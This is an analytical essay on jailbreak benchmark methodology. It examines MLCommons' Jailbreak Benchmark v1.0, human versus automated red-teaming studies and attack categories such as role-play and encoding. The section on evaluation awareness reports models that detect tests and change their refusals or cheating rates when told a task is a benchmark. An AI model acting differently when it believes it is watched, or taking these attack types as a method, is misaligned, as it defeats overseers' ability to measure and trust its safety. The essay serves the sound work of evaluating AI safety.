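Psycholinguists have had a similar argument about words. Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) summarise an objection from Raaijmakers and colleagues that researchers often match the words in their conditions instead of drawing them at random, which removes much of the bias that worried Clark. Crossing matches the requests, since the same ones appear with every type of template, but it doesn't match the templates, because a role-play template has no equivalent text among the encodings.

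The critic is right that random effects can't turn a hand-picked list into a random sample. But treating the templates as fixed solves the problem only if the researcher draws conclusions about those templates alone. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists often draw broad conclusions from models that treat only the participants as random, which can greatly increase false positives. A researcher who concludes something about "role-play" has already assumed a population of role-play templates. If the standard error leaves out differences between templates, the researcher also assumes that they are all equally strong, which is much less plausible than treating the ten as a rough sample.

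Researchers can make the population of templates less hypothetical by writing down which others they would have accepted. Kishore calls this set the universe of admissible observations, and excludes any rewording that changes what the test measures. Researchers can sometimes also sample from a real collection. Shen and colleagues drew some of their templates at random from prompts that users had shared, so those templates represent that collection.

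Neither step corrects the bias from keeping only templates that had worked before. This selection probably also makes the spread between templates too small. Judd and colleagues similarly point out that pretesting stimuli to make them more alike makes effects easier to detect but limits the conclusions to stimuli chosen in the same way. Ten rewordings of one successful template would count as ten in the formula but provide little information about other templates. Adding templates also doesn't help the results generalise to new models, since the strongest template can change from one training run to the next.

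The most convincing reply to the critic is to try new templates. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use a new but comparable set of stimuli, often a larger one. For a red-teaming dataset, a second team could write ten role-play templates from a description of the type, without knowing which of the originals had succeeded, and test them on the same requests. With the variances used above, chance alone would make two such sets differ by more than 14 points about one time in twenty, so a smaller gap would not be evidence against the original result.

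## How well does a current industry benchmark meet these conditions?

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems, released its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 in October 2026. The benchmark is a useful test case because its makers describe most of their choices and admit several faults. It takes its harmful requests and its definition of an unsafe response from AILuminate, the consortium's general safety benchmark.

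Maple and colleagues used 264 seed requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. They implemented twelve attacks and reported results for eleven. They tested eight open-weight models, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger. Each model received the seeds in plain form and again inside the attacks, and the same judge graded both sets of responses.

The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

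Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain seeds − share of safe responses under attack

A model that responds safely to 80 per cent of plain seeds and 60 per cent of attacks has a gap of 20 percentage points. This gap is the average main effect of the eleven attacks on these seeds. A negative gap means that the model responded safely at a higher rate under attack than without one.

This design has several strengths. Every attack has a baseline that uses the same seeds and generation settings, and each prompt gets one try. The makers took their definition of harm from a separate benchmark, so they couldn't adjust it to make the attacks look stronger. They also chose models by download count rather than by hand, with at most one per company in each size class.

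### Did every seed meet every attack?

Maple and colleagues never state this outright, and they withhold the list of which attacks they applied to which seeds. But readers can check this against the published percentages. With 24 seeds and eight models, each hazard should have 192 plain responses, and all eleven baseline rates match a whole number of responses out of 192.

In a full grid, each hazard would also have 24 × 11 × 8 = 2,112 responses under attack. Six of the eleven published rates correspond to a whole number of responses out of 2,112, whereas only about two would by chance. The other five match if between one and three responses are missing. Maple and colleagues also report that one attack accounts for roughly an eleventh of a model's responses under attack. The grid of 23,232 cells therefore seems to be almost full, with one response per cell, which avoids the distortions that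 unbalanced cells cause.

A full grid can still contain the wrong attacks. When a transformation was invalid or incomplete, Maple and colleagues replaced the prompt with one from a different attack in the same category. They publish averages by category, not by attack, so the substitutions probably distort the published figures only a little. However, they don't report how many prompts they replaced.

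Replacing invalid prompts also changes the estimand to the success rate of correctly built attacks. If a tenth of an attack's prompts are unusable and the rest succeed 30 per cent of the time, someone who uses the attack without checking its prompts will succeed only 27 per cent of the time.

### Choosing the seeds

Maple and colleagues sent about 12,000 AILuminate practice prompts to twelve models. They kept prompts that drew responses judged unsafe from at least two models, ranked these by how many models responded safely, and took the top 75 for each hazard. Two reviewers then chose 24 of the 75, favouring short, direct requests that had a clear harmful aim and would be easy to transform.

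The reasoning behind the screen is sensible. Two unsafe responses are some evidence that a request can elicit harmful content, and many safe ones show that there are refusals for an attack to overcome. But both rules affect the Resilience Gap. Ranking by safe responses favours seeds with a low baseline rate of unsafe responses, which leaves attacks more room to raise it. Requiring two unsafe responses favours seeds whose plain wording happens to avoid refusal, and a template may remove that advantage by changing the wording. The ranking tends to widen the gap and the two-failure rule tends to narrow it, but the published data don't show which effect is larger.

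A seed needed an unsafe rate of at least 2 in 12, or 16.7 per cent, to pass the screen. On the same seeds, the eight tested models had unsafe rates below 16.7 per cent for eight of the eleven hazards, including 1.56 per cent for Violent Crimes. Some of this drop is probably regression to the mean, although the tested models may also be safer than the screening models.

The judge's mistakes could also have let seeds through. If the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe responses, a request that all twelve models handle safely has a 12 per cent chance of getting two or more flags. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent, the chance is 34 per cent.

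Maple and colleagues avoided the most serious consequence of this screening by measuring the baseline on new responses. But they don't name the twelve screening models, so readers can't tell whether any were also among the eight tested. Li's work on screening panels suggests that an overlap could change a model's score.

The hand selection matters less for conclusions about the 75 candidate prompts per hazard than for conclusions about all the practice prompts, roughly 1,000 per hazard. On the 24 seeds selected for each hazard, role-play and template attacks led encoding attacks by at least 20 points. To reverse that result across the candidates, encoding would have to lead by about 10 points on the 51 rejected ones, which seems unlikely. Across all the practice prompts, a lead of half a point on the rest would be enough, because the seeds are such a small part of the total.

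The practice prompts are also public, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them. If that training worked better on the plain wording than on the transformed versions, it would lower the baseline and widen the gap.

### Choosing the attacks

Published attacks often have adjustable settings. Maple and colleagues tried a range of settings for each attack on about 15 development seeds and three models, and kept those with the highest success rates. None of the development seeds appears in the benchmark, so settings that succeeded on them by chance don't inflate the final results. Still, the attacks were tuned to succeed, and typical versions of them might do worse.

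Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the three models used for tuning and also one of the eight tested. It also helped write the prompts for one attack, which the team noticed only after running the benchmark. They disclosed the overlap, kept both the model and the attack, and acknowledged that Qwen's gap may be too large.

Maple and colleagues also calculated how much the attack that Qwen helped to write could have raised Qwen's unsafe rate. If that rate is R per cent under attack, removing one of eleven equally weighted attacks can lower it by at most (100 − R)/10 percentage points, which is six points when R is 40. They conclude that removing the attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade. But this limit covers only one attack, and Qwen's responses influenced the choice of settings for all eleven.

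The twelfth attack was the only one from the Content Framing and Deception category. Maple and colleagues left it out of the results because their judge couldn't grade the responses reliably. Leaving it out was better than publishing a figure they knew to be wrong, but the results cover only seven of the eight categories in their classification. If the missing attack had the same number of responses as each of the others, including it would put the overall gap between 6.0 points (if it never succeeded) and 14.3 points (if it always did).

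### Results and their precision

The overall unsafe rate rose from 11.08 per cent for plain seeds to 18.65 per cent under attack. The table shows the overall results and those for some hazards, with baseline counts calculated from the percentages.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% (3 of 192) | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% (7 of 192) | 17.85% | +14.20 |
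| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21% (10 of 192) | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% (34 of 192) | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06% (27 of 192) | 16.05% | +1.99 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31% (39 of 192) | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% (234 of 2,112) | 18.65% | +7.57 |

The Violent Crimes baseline depends on three responses, which could all have come from the same seed. Even if the responses were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.3 to 4.5 per cent. The increase under attack is still large, at about 12 points, when measured from the top of that range. For Sexual Content, the baseline alone has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the fall of 2.64 points is no evidence that attacks make models safer on that subject.

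Treating every response as independent gives the overall gap a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is too small for a claim about attacks of these kinds in general. The published category averages suggest that the eleven attacks have a standard deviation of roughly 8 to 10 points, and that variation alone gives a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

The overall gap also depends on the mix of attacks. The unsafe rate was 35.7 per cent for role-play and template attacks and 32.8 per cent for attacks that put the request in a structured format. Four other categories, including encoding and direct instructions to ignore the rules, had rates of 12.0 to 14.9 per cent, not far above the baseline. Replacing one of these weaker attacks with another role-play attack of average strength would raise the overall gap by about two percentage points.

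The differences between models are even larger. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. The average over all eight was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero, and the smaller models account for the entire overall gap. Maple and colleagues had planned to test five models of each size, but two of the small ones became unavailable through the service they used. If those two had behaved like the other small models, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

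In v0.5, an earlier version of the benchmark, the gap for text models was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall to 7.57 as progress, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

They also argue that the hazards with the lowest baselines had the largest gaps because models refuse these requests most often in plain form, which leaves more refusal behaviour for an attack to bypass. They add that hazards with a high baseline have less room to rise, but this can't explain much when every rate is below 23 per cent. The same pattern appears in log-odds, which rise by 2.5 for Violent Crimes and 0.3 for Hate.

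Judge error could also explain why the unsafe rates under attack are similar for all eleven hazards, falling between 14.78 and 22.66 per cent. If the judge often flags harmless responses because of their unusual format, it will push the rates for every hazard towards a similar level.

### How reliable is the judge?

The judge is a set of language models that scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives practical help. For nine of the hazards, a response counts as unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale, but for Privacy and Sexual Content only the enablement score matters.

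This system has advantages over a simple check for refusals. The judge tries to decode encoded responses before scoring them, and it can recognise a response that condemns an act but still explains how to carry it out. However, a model that endorses violence in character can count as unsafe without giving any useful information. Role-play templates may invite such endorsements more than other attacks do. Publishing separate rates for the two scales would show how much of these templates' lead comes from practical help.

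Maple and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels. The judge missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. They had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to make it flag more safe ones. They acknowledge that both error rates are above their target and that the rates of unsafe responses aren't precise estimates.

The published error rates can't be used to correct the results. Putting the overall rate under attack, 18.65 per cent, into the judge-error formula gives an impossible rate of (18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9), or −42 per cent. A judge that flagged 37.9 per cent of safe responses would have flagged more than 18.65 per cent of all responses, even if none were unsafe. Its false-positive rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark responses than on the labelled ones. One possible reason is that the labelled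 set contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

The labelled set has other limits. It contains 859 responses covering 15 seeds, ten attacks and twelve models, but none from two attacks the team added later. Nine people labelled an initial 40 responses, and reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. One person labelled the other 819. The team used these labels to choose the judge and reports no separate test set, so the error rates may be somewhat too low.

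A change in the judge's accuracy between plain and attacked prompts could produce a gap by itself. If 7 per cent of responses were truly unsafe in both conditions and the judge caught 83.6 per cent of them each time, false-positive rates of about 6 per cent for plain prompts and 14 per cent for attacked prompts would reproduce both published averages. Judge error seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the published figures don't rule that out.

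Maple and colleagues argue that grading models relative to a reference model absorbs part of the error. They divide each model's unsafe rate by that of the small model with the second-best baseline. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns a grade of "Very Good", and a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good".

An error shared by all models doesn't cancel out in a ratio, though. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 2 per cent for a model and 8 per cent for the reference. The true ratio is 0.25, which is graded "Very Good". If the judge detects 83.6 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, the measured rates are 11.5 and 15.9 per cent. The ratio becomes 0.72, and the model gets only "Good", although it still ranks ahead of the reference.

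The most important missing figures are the judge's error rates for each type of attack. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (February 2026) gave the lack of these figures as a reason not to publish results at that stage. They warned that overall accuracy could hide blind spots for particular attacks, and expected the next benchmark to assess the judge separately for each attack family. MLCommons (2026) repeated this recommendation when it announced the paper. The v1.0 report gives only overall error rates, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between role-play and encoding comes from the judge.

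### Why might attacks make a model safer?

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative Resilience Gaps. Chance may account for some of this. Each model's baseline comes from 264 responses, so a baseline of 11 per cent has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Sending the plain seeds several times would be an easy way to reduce this error.

Maple and colleagues offer several other explanations and say their data can't distinguish between them. A model may fail to understand a transformed prompt, or it may detect the harmful aim despite the transformation. It may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Finally, the judge may miss harmful content in an obfuscated response.

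Responses to harmless requests in the same templates would help separate these explanations, as would human labels for the responses that the judge called safe when the request was harmful.

| Explanation | Harmless request in the same template | Human check of "safe" responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't follow the prompt | Confused or irrelevant answer | Confused or irrelevant answers |
| The model refuses the template itself | Refusal | Refusals |
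| The model recognises the harmful aim | Useful answer | Refusals |
| The judge misses harmful content | Useful answer | Harmful answers |

A model that refuses the template itself will also refuse legitimate role-play, so its low unsafe rate would come partly from being less useful to ordinary users. To account for this, Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety and resilience scores alongside capability scores, since "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

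Results for each attack on each model would also help. If a model's negative gap came mostly from encoding attacks, a plausible cause would be that the model couldn't decode the requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that decoding failures may explain the low success of encoding attacks in general, because weaker models often can't decode requests that stronger ones can. Encoding could therefore affect small and large models differently for reasons unrelated to safety training.

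### Withheld details and planned changes

Maple and colleagues withhold the identities of the attacks, the transformed prompts, the code and the judge's exact configuration. They give two main reasons. Attackers could use the material, especially against open-weight models, which developers can't patch centrally. Developers could also train their models on the test prompts or tune them to satisfy the judge, which would raise scores without making the models more robust. The team keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers, and says a member organisation has already reviewed the attack implementations.

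They also withhold each model's results by hazard and by attack category. They accept that results this sensitive should be published with margins of error, but say they can't yet provide adequate ones. The judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so a margin of error would reflect sampling variation but not the judge's uncertainty. Each hazard also has only 24 seeds.

These reasons are strong for the prompts and for the most dangerous hazards. But without results for individual cells, outside readers can't reweight the averages, measure interactions or check whether one attack dominates its category. Some safer disclosures would help, such as the number of replaced prompts, the judge's error rates by attack category, and estimates of how much results vary between seeds, attacks and models. Maple and colleagues describe v1.0 as a "design study" for finding where the variation comes from, but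 they don't publish those estimates.

Version 1.1 is due to have more human labels, a more thorough process for settling disagreements, a new judge and more attacks. Its seeds will come from AILuminate's private test set. The team will also check whether any model to be tested was also used to generate attacks or judge responses, which should prevent another overlap like the one with Qwen. The better judge and labels should help explain the negative gaps. However, separating refusals triggered by the template from those triggered by the request is only a possibility for future work, so v1.1 may still not show whether the larger models refuse because a request is harmful or just because the prompt looks like a jailbreak.

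## Do the results hold for attacks that people discover themselves?

The makers of a crossed dataset fix its requests and templates before testing starts. Someone attacking a model for their own purposes decides what they want, tries some wording, reads the reply and changes approach. Crossing removes the connections between aim, wording and reply, so crossed results predict the success of these organic attacks only if little of that success comes from those connections.

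### What crossing removes

People who devise their own attacks choose wording that suits their aim. A story that plausibly explains why someone wants a persuasive email may not explain why they want malware, but a crossed dataset puts both requests into the same story. If attacks work better when the story fits the request, most cells in the grid contain weaker attacks than a person would have written.

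A human attacker also adapts to the model's replies, whereas a template sends the same text regardless. The person can ask for the missing part after a partial answer, and can change the subject or start again after a refusal.

People who devise their own attacks usually stop once they succeed, so the length of a conversation depends partly on how hard the model was to persuade. Suppose half of all aims have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding on each message, and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. On the first message, the average success rate is 30 per cent. By the fourth, most of the easy aims have already succeeded, so the rate among the remaining conversations is 16 per cent. Someone studying the transcripts might conclude that persistence makes models more resistant, even though each aim's chance of success stayed the same.

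Finally, the attacker chooses the aim and can switch to an easier one. The mix of requests in organic data therefore depends partly on what the model refused, whereas a crossed dataset includes every request on the list.

### Brunswik's objection to factorial experiments

The psychologist Egon Brunswik made a general version of this objection in the 1940s and 1950s, most fully in *Representative Design and Probabilistic Theory in a Functional Psychology* (1955). He argued that factorial experiments separate things that normally occur together and combine things that rarely or never do. Psychologists took care to sample people but not situations, so they had little basis for applying their results to life outside the laboratory.

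Brunswik's alternative was representative design, in which the researcher samples situations from the environment of interest and keeps their natural correlations. In a study of how people judge size, an experimenter stopped a student at intervals during her daily activities and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter would have chosen the sizes and distances of the objects she saw.

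A grid of 30 templates and 40 requests gives equal weight to 1,200 combinations, but attackers may use only a small fraction of them. The rest measure how a model handles prompts that nobody would send. Developers are also less likely to have covered unusual combinations in safety training, so results from those combinations may poorly predict how the model handles common ones.

The standard reply is that natural correlations prevent causal conclusions. Suppose attackers mostly use role-play for requests that the model would have answered anyway. Role-play will then have a high success rate in organic data even if it has no effect, and collecting more organic attacks will only reproduce this misleading pattern more precisely. Testing every request both with and without role-play removes the problem.

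Both arguments are right, but they concern different estimands. Forecasting how often attackers will succeed requires the combinations they actually use, while measuring the effect of role-play requires varying it independently of how easy the request is. These goals conflict seriously only if templates and requests interact strongly. In that case, a researcher can still cross templates with requests but omit the pairings no attacker would plausibly use, or give them less weight.

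### Human attackers against automated attacks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) is the largest comparison here. Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window, using 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people tried each request separately, for at most 30 minutes each, and a success had to pass both a human reviewer and a language-model judge. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each of which had to succeed within a single message.

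| Defence | Human attackers | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (changes internal representations) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT (adversarial training on internal states) | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa (trains refusal later in a response) | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet (closed commercial system) | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

These are success rates per request. On the first three defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all the automated attacks combined. The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

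The gap is too large to dismiss, but several things changed at once. People could send many messages, spend up to half an hour and choose between three temperature settings. More than 91 per cent of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests used more than one message. This suggests that conversation helped, but nobody asked the red-teamers to try a single message, so we don't know whether these attacks would have failed that way. Li and colleagues warn that the comparison is not one-to-one and does not establish that human red teaming is superior.

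How the defences rank matters more for the validity of benchmarks. Cygnet looked stronger than RR against automated attacks, but people broke it on 70.4 per cent of requests, compared with 51.7 per cent for RR. With 240 requests each, sampling error can't explain an 18.7-point difference, although different people may have attacked the two systems. Some topics, such as harassment, were also harder for automated attacks than for people. A benchmark that uses automated attacks can therefore rank both defences and topics differently from tests with human attackers.

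This is only indirect evidence about crossed datasets, because most of the automated attacks searched for new text instead of applying fixed templates. The human attacks were only partly organic, because the red-teamers were given their aims from HarmBench and developed only the wording. The study therefore shows what adaptation and skill can add when the requests are fixed, but not what people would have chosen to ask for.

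Government testers have more recently measured effort instead of a success rate. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. But the time its experts took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safeguards, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. A success rate measured at a fixed deadline could miss this improvement if the deadline were long enough. A universal jailbreak is also close to a template, so skilled attackers may spend hours discovering one that others can then reuse.

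### Attacks drawn from personal experience

The attackers had much more control over the content in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The 20 participants were students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, who are stereotyped as less able than graduates of universities in Seoul. Each had 45 minutes to make a chatbot produce harmful content about people like them.

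Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. The success rate is 63 per cent if ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80 per cent if they count as successes. Attempts averaged 6.7 turns and ranged from one to 26. Participants often built scenes, such as a job interview or a conversation between parents hiring a tutor, from discrimination they had experienced or feared. A general list of seed requests would probably have missed many of these aims.

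The attacks weren't entirely separate from templates, however. Kim and colleagues supplied optional templates, and most participants kept them open and adapted them. Participants also made their own templates by keeping a successful structure and changing the role or setting. One participant used role-play in five of eight attempts. This weakens Brunswik's objection a little, since real attackers do reuse wording across aims. But they usually reuse an outline and fill it with details that suit the new aim.

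It is hard to draw causal conclusions from organic data, as the results for particular strategies show. Role-play succeeded in 26 of 37 attempts (70 per cent), while asking the model to report on society's attitudes succeeded in 7 of 16 (44 per cent). The difference has a standard error of about 15 points even if the attempts were independent, and they probably weren't, because each person made about four attempts. Participants also improved after their first success, so a strategy could look more effective just because people tended to use it later.

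Gradually intensifying a conversation had a 100 per cent success rate. But people are more likely to intensify a conversation that is already going well, so the strategy may not have caused all of that success. In a crossed experiment, researchers would avoid this problem by deciding in advance which conversations to intensify.

### How organic data are filtered

Many organic collections contain only successes. Li and colleagues, for example, released 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, after removing sensitive material. Such collections are useful for finding out what can work, but they can't show how often a tactic works, because calculating a success rate requires the failed attempts as well. If a tactic accounts for 30 per cent of the successful conversations, it could be a strong tactic that few people tried or a weak one that nearly everyone tried.

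The results also depend on who takes part. Li and colleagues used experienced red-teamers with university degrees, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. Kim and colleagues recruited people with relevant personal experience but excluded seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of further trauma. Both choices are reasonable, but neither group represents the people who attack models in ordinary use.

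*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) studied how the attacker's ability affects success, using language models in place of people. It tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models with two methods that imitate human attackers. The attackers' average success correlated strongly (above 0.84) with their scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. If people differ in a similar way, an organic success rate depends as much on who the attackers were as on the target model.

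### The instructions given to attackers

The instructions can change the result even when the attacker and target stay the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied widely in length, in their use of examples and in whether they defined harm. They then simulated the effect of such differences.

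A language model rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for human red-teamers. It produced a version of each for every combination of three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. The same model then wrote and refined 100 attacks from each set against each of five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

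| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad area of harm / narrower area / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues fitted a mixed model in log-odds, with random intercepts for the target model, the area of harm and the source text. All four features were statistically significant. A target model one standard deviation weaker than average had 1.31 times the odds of a successful attack, and an area of harm one standard deviation easier had 1.24 times the odds. These changes would raise a success rate of about 17 per cent to about 21 and 20 per cent respectively. The choice of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, although three areas and five models are too few to estimate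 either variation precisely.

The results for examples and definitions are weaker than the number of attacks suggests, because Feffer and colleagues did not randomise these features, which came with the five source texts. The averages imply that two of the five texts contained examples. Even if those two had the highest success rates, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten. They may also have differed from the others in tone, rules or suggested strategies. Length wasn't randomised either, and its effect is less clear than the table suggests. Long instructions had a higher raw success rate than short ones, but a lower one after adjustment for the other features.

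The researchers assigned the level of detail, but the most detailed instructions named only one specific harm in each of the three areas. The comparison could therefore reflect those three harms rather than detail in general. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and autonomy, but for psychological harm the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7 per cent. The mixed model has no random effect for each of the 45 instruction sets, so its p-values are probably too small.

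No people took part in the simulation, and one judge graded all the responses. Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model as attacker and then as target, and found the same main patterns. This makes it less likely that the findings are specific to one attacking model, but people may follow, ignore or misread instructions in ways that a language model doesn't.

### Do templated prompts look like tests?

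A templated prompt could also give misleading results if the model treats it as a test. Many templates have been public for years, and Chang and colleagues found signs that some had appeared in their models' training data. A model could therefore recognize a template even though it receives one prompt at a time and can't detect the repetition across the dataset. A harmful request in a familiar template, with no earlier conversation, may look more like a benchmark prompt than a real user's message.

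If a model refuses a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, it will probably also refuse a real attacker who uses the same template, so the benchmark result is correct. But if the model refuses because the prompt looks like an evaluation, the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

Models can often tell evaluations from real use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B could separate the two, and correctly classed current safety evaluations as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real traffic. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations.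 Those evaluations covered scheming, cheating, coding, mathematics and other research questions, but not jailbreak templates.

Models sometimes state in their reasoning that they are being evaluated. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did so in 26.8 per cent of runs on tests for scheming, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Tests for scheming examine a model's own conduct, so the 26.8 per cent figure can't be applied directly to jailbreak benchmarks. Testers find such statements by reading a model's reasoning, which may be getting harder to rely on. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

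The format of a prompt may explain much of a model's ability to recognise tests. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested open-weight models on prompts that crossed format (benchmark-like or casual) with context (evaluation or real use). Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 (0.5 is chance) at telling evaluations from real use on ordinary transcripts, but 0.508 when format no longer indicated the answer. If models judge by format, a template's layout alone could make it look like a test, and two templates could differ in how test-like they look.

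It is much harder to predict what a model will do once it has noticed that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues also sent 200 HarmBench requests to 35 models with different introductory statements. Average compliance was 18.0 per cent for the original requests, 13.2 per cent with a statement that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent with a statement that the situation was real. Since opposite statements had similar effects, the models may have been reacting to any reminder that the answer mattered.

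Other studies have found effects in both directions:

- *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when told that safety researchers would review its response. Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse.
- *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a way of adjusting a model's internal activity to raise or lower its awareness of being tested. According to *Do LLMs comply differently during tests*, raising it increased one model's compliance with harmful tasks presented as real from 36.2 to 56.3 per cent. In another model, lowering it increased compliance from 20.1 to 41.8 per cent.
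- In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line stating that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's changed only from 57 to 53. This concerns cheating on a task, not answering harmful requests.

A statement about testing itself combines more than one treatment. Telling a model that safety researchers will read its answer suggests a test, but it also gives a respectable reason for the request. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, separated the effect of stating that a task is an evaluation from the effect of stating what it measures. They studied agents that encountered warnings or restrictions during long tasks, and found that all six models did worse in evaluations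 than in comparable real use. Stating that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating what it was meant to measure substantially improved performance when the statement was correct and substantially worsened it when the statement was wrong.

These results rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that every benchmark makes models look a few points safer than they are. None of these studies compares templated jailbreaks with organic ones, which is the comparison that matters most for crossed datasets. A direct comparison would use the same aims in both forms, measure how often a detector classes each form as a test, and check whether the more test-like prompts get different responses. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* offers part of the method. It rewrites test-like prompts to resemble real use while keeping their meaning, then compares the paired responses. Rewriting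 a jailbreak, though, might also remove the feature that made the template work.

### Connecting crossed and organic results

Researchers could measure how much matching wording to aim helps an attack by separating the two and recombining them. Suppose they collect 40 single-message organic attacks, including failures, and write each aim as a plain request. Crossing the 40 wordings with the 40 aims gives 1,600 combinations, including the 40 original pairings. Every wording and every aim appears exactly once among those 40, so differences in their average strength cancel out. If the original pairings succeed 50 per cent of the time and the rest 20 per cent, the 30-point gap comes from the match between wording and aim.

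The researchers would need to collect new responses to the original attacks, because people may have stopped after a lucky reply. They would also have to leave out any attack whose wording makes sense only with its original aim. Those attacks may be the best matched, so the experiment would tend to underestimate the value of matching. Conversations are even harder to recombine, because each later message responds to the model's previous reply.

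*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) tried part of this approach. It extracted jailbreak tactics from logs of ordinary chatbot conversations, grouped them into about 5,700 clusters, and used a language model to combine several tactics with harmful requests. Shen and colleagues had earlier crossed whole prompts collected from users with a new list of questions. Both projects took wording from organic attacks to produce or test jailbreaks on other requests, and neither aimed to measure what the original pairings of wording and request had contributed.

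Reweighting takes less work because it uses existing results. The researcher classifies organic attempts by type of template and request, then weights each cell of the crossed dataset by its share of those attempts. In the earlier invented example, template A succeeds on 80 per cent of X requests and 20 per cent of Y requests, while B succeeds on 30 and 50 per cent. The simple average of the four cells is 45 per cent. Suppose attackers make equal numbers of X and Y requests, but use A for 90 per cent of the X requests and B for 90 per cent of the Y requests. The weighted average is then 61 per cent. Each template and each type of request still accounts for half the attempts, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from how attackers pair them.

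The weights have to come from all attempts, not just successful ones. Reweighting also assumes that a templated attack succeeds as often as an organic attack of the same type. It can correct the mix of attack types, but it can't correct for the lack of adaptation in templated attacks.

Williams and colleagues avoided weights by sampling real conversations directly, which is close to what Brunswik recommended. They took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast the new model's behaviour after release. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Using prompts chosen because they had caused earlier failures gave the correct direction in only 7. This is evidence that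 a representative sample can forecast changes better than a deliberately difficult one.

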